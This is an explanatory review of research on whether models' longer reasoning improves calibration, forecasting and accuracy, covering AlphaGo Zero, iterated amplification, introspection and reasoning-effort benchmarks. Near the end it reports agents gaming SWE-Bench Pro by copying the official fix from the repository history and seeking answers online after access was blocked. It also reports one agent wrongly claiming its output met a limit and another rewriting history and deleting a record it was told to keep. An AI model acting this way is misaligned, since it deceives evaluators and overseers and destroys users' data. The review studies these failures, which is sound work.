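Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property without a judge. They had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context, and calculated the exact probability it gave each option at every turn. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers began the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Training the model to be consistent with itself had a similar effect and didn't reduce its accuracy.

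This shows that a model's beliefs can be made more coherent fairly easily. It doesn't test reasoning, because the model gave only answers, without arguments. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's uncertainty, which would explain why the probabilities settle. But a confidently wrong model would then be shown a list of wrong answers and keep repeating them, so its beliefs would settle without becoming correct.

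### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, a 2025 paper, presents the optimistic case. It found that reasoning models' calibration improved as their chains of thought unfolded. Models that weren't trained to reason also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking. Since their training hadn't changed, the slow thinking itself probably caused the improvement.

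Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the label showing how confident the scientists were, and asked models to restore it. Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence as its thinking budget grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model without search, chose the right label 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% when it could search.

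The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lacombe and colleagues measured whether a model could identify the IPCC's confidence in a statement. A model could get that wrong and still judge accurately how likely its own answer was to be right. The search result also calls for caution, since the IPCC prints the confidence label in brackets after each statement and a model that finds the report can simply copy it. Still, the findings fit Elga's distinction between information and judgment. The model lacked a fact about what a group of scientists had written, and more thinking could not supply it.

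Estimates of statistics show the same limit. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true figure, at up to three levels of reasoning effort. The ranges contained the true figure only 9 to 44% of the time. Higher effort produced wider ranges, but across all the models these were not significantly more likely to contain the true figure.

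That average combines models with different results. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Comparisons for some other models are unreliable because those models skipped questions. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens 89% of the time before it could answer, and the questions it did answer were probably easier.

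Overconfidence this consistent can at least be corrected. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to measure how large each model's errors were compared with the width of its ranges. They then widened the ranges on the remaining questions to match, which in most cases brought the share of ranges containing the truth close to 95%. For example, if a model's error was at most three times the width of its range on 95% of the measured questions, a later estimate of 20% with a range 4 points wide would get a corrected range of 8% to 32%. A user with such a record can adjust a model's stated confidence instead of accepting or ignoring it.

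### One model, several effort levels

Forecasts that have since resolved give the most direct evidence, provided that the same model answers the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, did this with numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models had to give a range that would contain the answer 90% of the time:

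| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Every figure is below 90%, so all four models were overconfident at every setting. More reasoning reduced the overconfidence in three of them, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. A model could raise these percentages by giving very wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalizes both width and misses. That score followed the same pattern of improvement.

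In their data, when models could search a collection of news articles, the ranges contained the answer about 86% of the time after one round of searching, but only 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this happened because harder questions took more rounds, not because research makes forecasts worse. Long chains of thought look harmful in mathematics for the same reason.

*ConfidenceBench* also found the best result at a middle level of effort. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The standard and high-effort scores are so close that the extra effort may have made no difference, but low effort was clearly worse.

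Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots, and enters many of its own with the same prompt and the same source of news. In the spring 2026 tournament, whose results Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, two of its models competed both with and without a high reasoning setting. The scores measure how much better a bot did than the others:

| Model | Without the high setting | With the high setting |
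|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 |

Both models did better with more reasoning. The margins of error overlap, so neither comparison is conclusive on its own, even with 297 questions. But the two results are consistent with each other and with most of the numerical forecasts.

These bots are much better forecasters than the models He and colleagues studied, which did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. In the following tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out luck, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The older evidence of entrenchment may therefore be a poor guide to the best current systems.

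How a model reasons can matter as well as how much. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, using questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They began with an ordinary agent that searched the web, weighed the results in prose and chose a probability.

They compared it with a more structured method, in which the same model first calculated a starting probability from a simple quantitative model, such as one based on a share's past price movements. It then listed other relevant facts and gave each a multiplier for the odds. If the starting probability is 40%, the odds are 2 to 3, and a fact with a multiplier of 1.5 makes them even, which is 50%. Across all the Polymarket questions, this method lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123, while the market's own prices scored 0.149.

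The method also guards against one way that reasoning could entrench a belief. In ordinary prose, a model can mention the same fact twice in different words and become more confident each time. If it counted the fact above twice, it would end at 60% instead of 50%. Cao and colleagues required the model to merge facts that had the same underlying cause and drop any that the starting probability already covered. They didn't measure entrenchment, so we don't yet know whether these rules reduce it.

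### Persuaded by a chain of thought

People often find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with a fluent explanation. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether models do too. They had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got only 23% right. Other models then judged whether each answer was correct, with or without seeing the reasoning behind it. These percentages follow from their counts:

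| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weakest judge accept nearly every answer. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers. Tu and colleagues think DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong.

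GPT-4o's row is mildly reassuring about the Martingale Score study, which used GPT-4o to read the chains, because Qwen3-8B's reasoning hardly affected how many wrong answers GPT-4o accepted. But the study also included an earlier version of the DeepSeek model whose chains persuaded every judge, so some of the entrenchment it measured could come from good writing swaying GPT-4o's judgments.

To find out what makes a chain persuasive, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When these came at the start of the chain, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of answers, down from 91%, and GPT-4o accepted 18%, down from 49%. Since the sentences had no bearing on whether the answers were right, the models' judgments depended partly on how smoothly the text read.

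The experiment compared giving judges a chain with giving them none, so it doesn't show that a longer chain is more persuasive than a shorter one. The judges also had to reach a verdict immediately, and might have been harder to fool if they had reasoned first.

A model that defers to its own longer answer is in a similar position to these judges, since it has just read everything it wrote. Tu and colleagues had three Qwen3 models judge their answers right after writing them. The 8-billion-parameter model approved 61% of its answers, though only 37% were right. A fresh copy that read the same reasoning approved 62%, and one that saw only the answers approved 54%. Hiding the reasoning helped the 14-billion-parameter model by a similar amount but didn't help the largest, which approved about 80% or more of its answers either way, though only 46% were right. For small models like these, approval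 after rereading long reasoning is poor evidence that the answer is correct, and asking a fresh copy of the same model adds little.

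## Predicting one's own longer analysis: AlphaGo Zero and language models

A model can adopt the conclusion of an hour's reasoning without doing the reasoning only if it can predict that conclusion. The best-known system that learned to predict its own analysis is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017 (DeepMind, 2017). It started with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules and trained on games it played against itself.

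### A network trained on its own search

Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network immediately produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. That is its quick answer. Its longer answer comes from a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

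1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined, and the network evaluates that position. The simulations favor moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good evaluations, and moves they have rarely tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move and turns the counts into probabilities π. It picks its move using these.
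3. It plays against itself until the game ends, and records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1.
4. It adjusts the network to match π and to predict z. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the network's probability for move a and πₐ is the search's. (A further term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.) The first part, divided by four, is the Brier score of the network's forecast of the winner. The second part is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. With two possible moves, if the search gives them 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the second part is 0.79. It falls to 0.61 once the network also gives 0.7 and 0.3.

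When the network can't predict where a search will end, which is often, its best estimate for each move is the average of the probabilities the search might reach. If the search changes the probabilities in a direction the network could have predicted, the next training update removes some of the difference. Training therefore pushes the network towards the martingale property.

DeepMind trained its final version for 40 days on 29 million games, then rated it against earlier programs with five seconds per move. On this scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning:

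| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan did with a search running on 176 graphics processors. So a system can learn to anticipate much of its own analysis. But the full program was still 2,130 Elo points stronger than its network alone. If the Elo scale holds over so wide a gap, the full program would be favored by more than 100,000 to 1 in a game between them.

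The gap between the network and its search persists partly because a better network also improves the search, so the network is always predicting a stronger player than itself. Some results may also be impossible to predict without doing the calculation. Human beginners learn ladders early, which are sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

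### What the winner adds

The search relies on the network to evaluate positions, so without another source of information, each could reinforce the other's mistakes. If the network overrates a corner formation, the search will overrate it too, the program will play it more often, and the network will learn to rate it even higher.

The game's result prevents this circularity, because the rules determine the winner regardless of the network's evaluation. If the program rates certain positions as even but loses 60% of the games that pass through them, training lowers their estimated value towards −0.2.

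This correction is limited because both players are the same program, so a weakness that neither exploits can survive. Games against different opponents are a better test, and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11.

It also matters whose judgment the network learns to predict. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

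### When looking further ahead makes play worse

A network benefits from predicting the result of a search only if that result is better than the network's initial output. Deeper search does not always give better moves, though until about 1980 nearly everyone who wrote game-playing programs assumed it did. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random.

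The examples in that work were theoretical, but in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each containing a randomly chosen 1 or 0. The players take turns, one cutting the board in half vertically and discarding one half, the other doing the same horizontally, until a single square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins.

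A natural way to judge a position is to count its 1s. The program looks some number of moves ahead, counts the 1s in every position it could reach, and works backwards on the assumption that each player will choose what is best for them. Nau calculated how often this picks the right move when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. Nau then simulated a second game with the same rules, in which the squares are filled so that neighboring positions resemble each other. With 14 moves left to play, the results were:

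| Moves looked ahead | Right move, Pearl's game | Right move, similar neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, looking 12 moves ahead is no better than tossing a coin. Counting 1s doesn't cause this, because it becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. With three moves left, looking one move ahead is right 95% of the time. The deeper search therefore made worse decisions despite using better estimates. Looking 13 moves ahead, however, finds the right move every time, because only two squares are then left and the number of 1s in them shows who will win.

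The two games differ in whether the values of neighboring positions are independent. When they are, as in Pearl's game, a winning move can lead to nearly the same mixture of good and bad positions as a losing one, so misjudging a few positions is enough to reverse the choice. When neighboring positions have similar values, a good move leads mostly to good positions, so isolated misjudgments do less harm. Nau thought this was probably one reason deeper search helps in chess and checkers.

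Looking further ahead can hurt, even in familiar games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where it does in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

The kind of search that AlphaGo Zero uses can also make decisions worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied artificial games in which, at the harshest setting, a player who can win always has exactly one winning move. Suppose each position offers two moves. After the right move and one reply, you are winning in every possible position, compared with half of them if you chose the wrong move. That difference of 50 percentage points halves with every further move. Ten moves after the choice, it is about a tenth of a point, so a search that averages over positions that deep gives the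 two moves nearly the same score. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that if the search explores widely enough, more search leads to worse decisions even when it evaluates every position perfectly. Their proof needs an extreme amount of exploration, but their experiments found the effect in a range of these games.

The ratings show that search greatly improved AlphaGo Zero's play, so Go as a whole is evidently not like Pearl's game. But if DeepMind had used the same training loop on Pearl's game, with a deep search like Nau's and without training the network to predict the winner, the network would have learned to predict essentially random choices.

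### Training a model towards its considered answers

Unlike a game of Go, most questions have no set rules and no winner. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it.

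Take the question of whether the tenant can leave early. A person splits it into parts, such as whether the lease has a break clause, whether the tenant has met its conditions, and whether the landlord has agreed to anything else. Copies of a model answer the parts and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer immediately, and the person uses copies of the improved model for harder questions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, writes the loop as

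A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify gives the human many copies of the model to work with, and Distil trains a fast model to imitate the result.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares capability amplification to the way AlphaGo Zero learns Go. AlphaGo Zero uses search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network to predict the search's results. In capability amplification, a model similarly learns to give immediately the answer it would have reached with more time and help, so training builds in deference to its longer reasoning.

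The main worry is that errors compound. Suppose a question has ten parts, the model gets each part right 99% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all ten parts are. Then it is right about 90% of the time. If the model learns to give answers with that accuracy, and each answer in the next round needs ten of them to be right, accuracy falls to about 37%.

A good check can keep the error rate from growing. If someone corrects nine in ten of the wrong final answers, just under 1% are still wrong after the first round, which is no worse than at the start, and every later round can do the same. In Go, the result of the game provides a similar check. For a question about a lease, the person would have to check the answer, and they may be unable to judge one that took thousands of steps to produce.

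Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that might make the approach fail, including errors that amplification makes worse and that nobody can easily control, and important kinds of thinking that people can't safely break into parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that no concrete version of the scheme resolved them all at once. The arithmetic above supports the narrower point that the loop needs a check that keeps working as the questions get harder, but it can't establish whether people could provide one.

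### Ethical dilemmas

Today's language models may be able to forecast their own deliberation to some extent, although nobody set out to train them to do it. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench.

One task uses ethical dilemmas with two options. A model generated 750 of them by combining a moral conflict, such as honesty against kindness, with a relationship, a setting and a complication. The researchers kept the 196 on which a panel of three models, including the one that wrote them, disagreed strongly. They then asked each model under test for its probability of choosing each option in three ways:

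- **Reasoned choice.** The model reasons step by step and then gives its probabilities. The researchers averaged ten attempts.
- **Quick choice.** The model gives its probabilities immediately. This is the baseline.
- **Prediction.** The prompt tells the model that it is about to reason through the dilemma in detail, and asks it to predict, without solving it now, what its future self will conclude.

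The quick choice is a sensible baseline because a model often reaches the same view with or without reasoning. On every dilemma where it does, a prediction that merely repeated the quick choice would look accurate.

To compare the answers, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here p is the reasoned choice and q is either the quick choice or the prediction. If a model chooses option A with probability 0.8 after reasoning, a quick choice of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19 and a prediction of 0.7 has a divergence of 0.03.

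OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the most striking result. Naphade and colleagues collected its reasoned choices at five levels of effort, from none to extra high, and found that its predictions of those choices were, on average, much closer to them than its quick choices were. They conclude that the model has access to the outcome of its reasoning without carrying it out.

### Self-knowledge or a more careful first answer?

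Besides the request for a forecast, the prediction prompt includes a mention of detailed, step-by-step reasoning and an instruction for the model to consider its own biases. These additions might simply make the model answer more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one.

Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for this in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When the model was predicting, its attention was spread over more of the dilemma than when it was choosing quickly. Copying the spread-out pattern into the quick choice reproduced about 24% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a "more careful and broad analysis". If that is right, the model is partly solving the dilemma better, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

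However, the paper prints two versions of the baseline prompt, and one already tells the model to think carefully before giving its probabilities. If GPT-5.2 received that version, being told to think carefully can't be the whole explanation.

Hedging could also produce the result, because overconfidence greatly increases the divergence. If a model's quick choice is 0.95 and its reasoned choice is 0.6, the quick choice has a divergence of 0.56, while a forecast of 0.5 has one of only 0.02. A model that became less certain whenever it had to predict the future would therefore appear to predict its own reasoning well. Comparing the predictions with a constant forecast of 50%, and with quick choices moved part of the way towards 50%, would show how much hedging contributes.

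The researchers also had models predict one another. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that predictions rest only on general knowledge of how language models behave. But the average combines four tasks, including one where a model guesses a word from clues it wrote itself, and the eleven models didn't include GPT-5.2.

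Even a perfect version of this comparison wouldn't establish whether a model has self-knowledge. A model's quick choice comes from the same training as its reasoned one, so even without any self-knowledge, it would often predict the reasoned choice better than an outsider could. Similarly, I may predict my vote more accurately than my neighbor does just by saying which candidate I like.

If one extra sentence in the prompt moves a quick answer closer to the reasoned answer, the model gets some of the benefit of reasoning with almost no extra computation, whether it has foreseen its conclusion or only thought a little harder. Which of these happened matters less for deference than the fact that the dilemmas have no agreed answers. Without agreed answers, the experiment can show that a model foresees where its reasoning will lead, but not that the conclusion is right.

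### Reading the answer early

Researchers can also look for the conclusion inside the model while it is still reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to find the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They interrupted the model and forced it to answer. They also had another model read the text so far and report whether the first model had settled on an answer.

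On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could tell the answer from the text. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

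On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1 they improved almost exactly together, so the conclusion seems to have formed as the model wrote. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose activations and forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of its text even on the hard questions.

Reasoning can also overturn an early answer on an easy question. Asked what a line of Python 3 would print, DeepSeek-R1 first favored an answer that is correct for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%, and stopping there would have returned the wrong answer. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another option.

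On average, though, stopping when the probe was confident worked well, saving up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions with similar accuracy. Accepting slightly lower accuracy saves more. DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original performance on the science questions with half the tokens, so a score of 80% would drop to about 78%. These results are better than those of the stopping rules for mathematics described earlier, although distinguishing between only four possible conclusions is an easier task.

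A forced answer is noisier than these averages suggest. Datta and colleagues' small models rarely changed their answers, but on multiple-choice and numerical questions the forced answer flipped briefly and then returned about three times per chain. Qwen3-4B generated an average of 760 more tokens after its final lasting change of answer.

These experiments suggest that a model can best predict the result of its longer reasoning on questions where that reasoning would change little. When the quick and longer answers nearly always agree, the quick answer is a good forecast of the longer one. On the science questions, where reasoning improves accuracy most, the conclusion is not yet present when the reasoning begins.

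### Knowing the conclusion and knowing it is right

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. A probe that is 95% confident of option B is therefore predicting that the model will answer B. Suppose such predictions match the model's final answer on 95 of 100 questions, and the final answer is correct on 70. The predicted option is then correct on between 65 and 75 questions, and anyone who read the 95% as the probability that B is correct would be badly overconfident.

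David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe on 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an 84% chance of ranking a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

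Much of that ability may come from recognizing hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that used only this grouping would score about 0.77. Within each group, where the grouping doesn't help, David's probe scored 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. It therefore detects something beyond the two levels of difficulty, but less than 0.84 suggests. David also cut every response off at 512 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models usually need for such problems, so the probe may partly predict whether the model would finish within the limit.

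## The reasoning-effort setting on 2026 models

David's probe read four tokens of a model's reasoning before predicting whether the model would succeed, but a developer using a 2026 model has to choose the reasoning effort before the model writes anything. Nor can the developer tell from a good result whether the choice was right. A coding agent that fixes a bug at the highest setting might have fixed it at the lowest for a fraction of the price, and few people pay for a second run to find out.

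### What the setting changes

The setting affects more than the length of the chain of thought. According to Anthropic, a Claude model at low effort tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and start work without explaining its plan. Given long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude can skip thinking on simple requests at low and medium effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at the two levels above high.

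With more effort, an agent can open more files as well as think longer, so it can gain what Elga calls information, and not only judgment.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI recommends the top level by default. Anthropic recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and describes the gains above that level as uneven. It warns that the maximum setting on the older Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some tasks. OpenAI recommends extra-high effort only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. Developers also have to measure again with each new model, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. For example, "high" on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount from "high" on Sonnet 5.

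Developers also build the setting in different ways (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*). Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the chain of thought. Kimi K3's training penalized runs that exceeded a token budget, and Inkling's penalized every token. None of these methods guarantees that a model will solve at high effort every problem it solves at low effort.

Researchers disagree about whether the setting works as a limit or as a multiplier. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six sets of reasoning problems. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at low effort as at high. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps reasoning, while training determines how much each problem gets. Sun and colleagues found something closer to a multiplier in newer models. Even tasks that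 a model solved at every setting cost more at higher effort, in one case 42 times as much. The tasks may explain some of the difference. A model has little left to do once it has the answer to a sum with two-digit numbers, but a coding agent can always run another test.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks at up to five settings. Two of their benchmarks ask for a single answer: the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME and the 198 science questions of GPQA. In the other two, the model works as an agent over many steps. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro, from which the team took 44 tasks, asks for changes to real software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored as follows (the last row comes from a version of SWE-Bench Pro in which the team had closed a loophole):

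| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

In every row, more than half of the improvement comes from the first step, from no reasoning to low effort. Weaker models have more to gain from the later steps. GPT-5.6-luna's AIME score, for example, rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high. But Inkling solved more terminal tasks with no reasoning (42.7%) than at any other setting.

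GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At extra-high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. At its highest setting, each of the eight models failed at least one terminal task that it had solved at its lowest.

Chance could explain the failures on those eight tasks, because the agent attempted each task only once per setting and can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks at either setting, and always solves or always fails the other 63. Two runs would then have different results on about 13 tasks even though the setting made no difference. GPT-5.6-sol's two runs had different results on 13. If each of those was equally likely to favor either setting, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen 58% of the time.

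Sun and colleagues give the same warning. They also examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four published runs per task at each setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and extra-high effort. However, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so the team doesn't treat them as evidence that more effort makes a model less likely to solve a task. Someone with one result from each of GPT-5.6-sol's top two settings can therefore learn almost nothing from the setting about which result to trust.

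### What agents do with the extra effort

SWE-Bench Pro had a loophole because its software came with a full history of changes, which could include the official fix for the problem the agent had to solve. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort.

On one task, the agent with no reasoning worked out the repair from the description and the code. At extra-high effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, replaced its own file with a copy of it, and confirmed that the copy was exact. Both runs passed; the first cost 19 cents and the second cost $1.00.

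Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up an answer online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 9.1% at low. Raising the effort from low to extra-high had lifted its score from 61.4% to 77.3% in the original test, but in the corrected test it scored 59.1% at both settings. The original gain had come mostly from searching harder for someone else's solution.

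Without the loophole, five of the eight models still solved more of the corrected tasks at their highest setting than at their lowest reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. With only 44 tasks, any single comparison is uncertain.

Agents also check their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues used a model to label each step an agent took, then counted the steps spent planning or checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, the average count rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks did not change the outcome in either group.

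An agent's checks can miss important errors because they depend on its own understanding of the task. In a task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test showed that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. GLM-5.2, told to clean up a software repository, did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

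### Missing computation or missing information

Extra effort should help when a model has the facts it needs and hasn't yet worked out what follows from them, or when it can go and find the facts. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, tested the second possibility on a large scale. They simulated a food delivery company in New York and gave agents its business records, 7.5 billion rows in 235 tables. The 210 tasks include forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and building dashboards. Average scores out of 100 were:

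| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |

All seven GPT-6 and Claude models with an effort setting improved with each increase in effort, though in one case by only 0.4 points. If effort made no difference, a model's four scores would come out in ascending order one time in 24, so this result is very unlikely to be chance for all seven models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max stopped improving after medium effort.

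One dashboard task helps explain the gains. The agent had to work out which customers were members when the company sent them an offer. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. In 24 of 47 combinations of model and setting, the agent inferred membership from the contract dates and failed. Only Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol published the right table. Each succeeded at extra-high effort and failed at every lower setting.

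GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates. It then compared its list with the orders on which the company had applied a member discount, found 1,057 that didn't fit, and started over. This check was better than the one in the DNA task because the orders were evidence from outside the agent's reasoning. The records were available at every effort setting, so the only thing missing at low effort was the work of finding and comparing them. More effort doesn't ensure that an agent uses such evidence well, though. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a similar mismatch but still chose the wrong rule.

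Sometimes a sentence in the prompt improves results more than any effort setting. In another group of tasks, the agent had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from couriers' bonuses, which the company pays to avoid more expensive surge pay. GPT-6 Astra, at extra-high effort, made careful statistical estimates and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. Its plan would have lost money, and it scored 0. Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses from the same prompt and scored 99. When Tomitsuka and colleagues stated that purpose in the prompt and mentioned that the records contained a useful experiment, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

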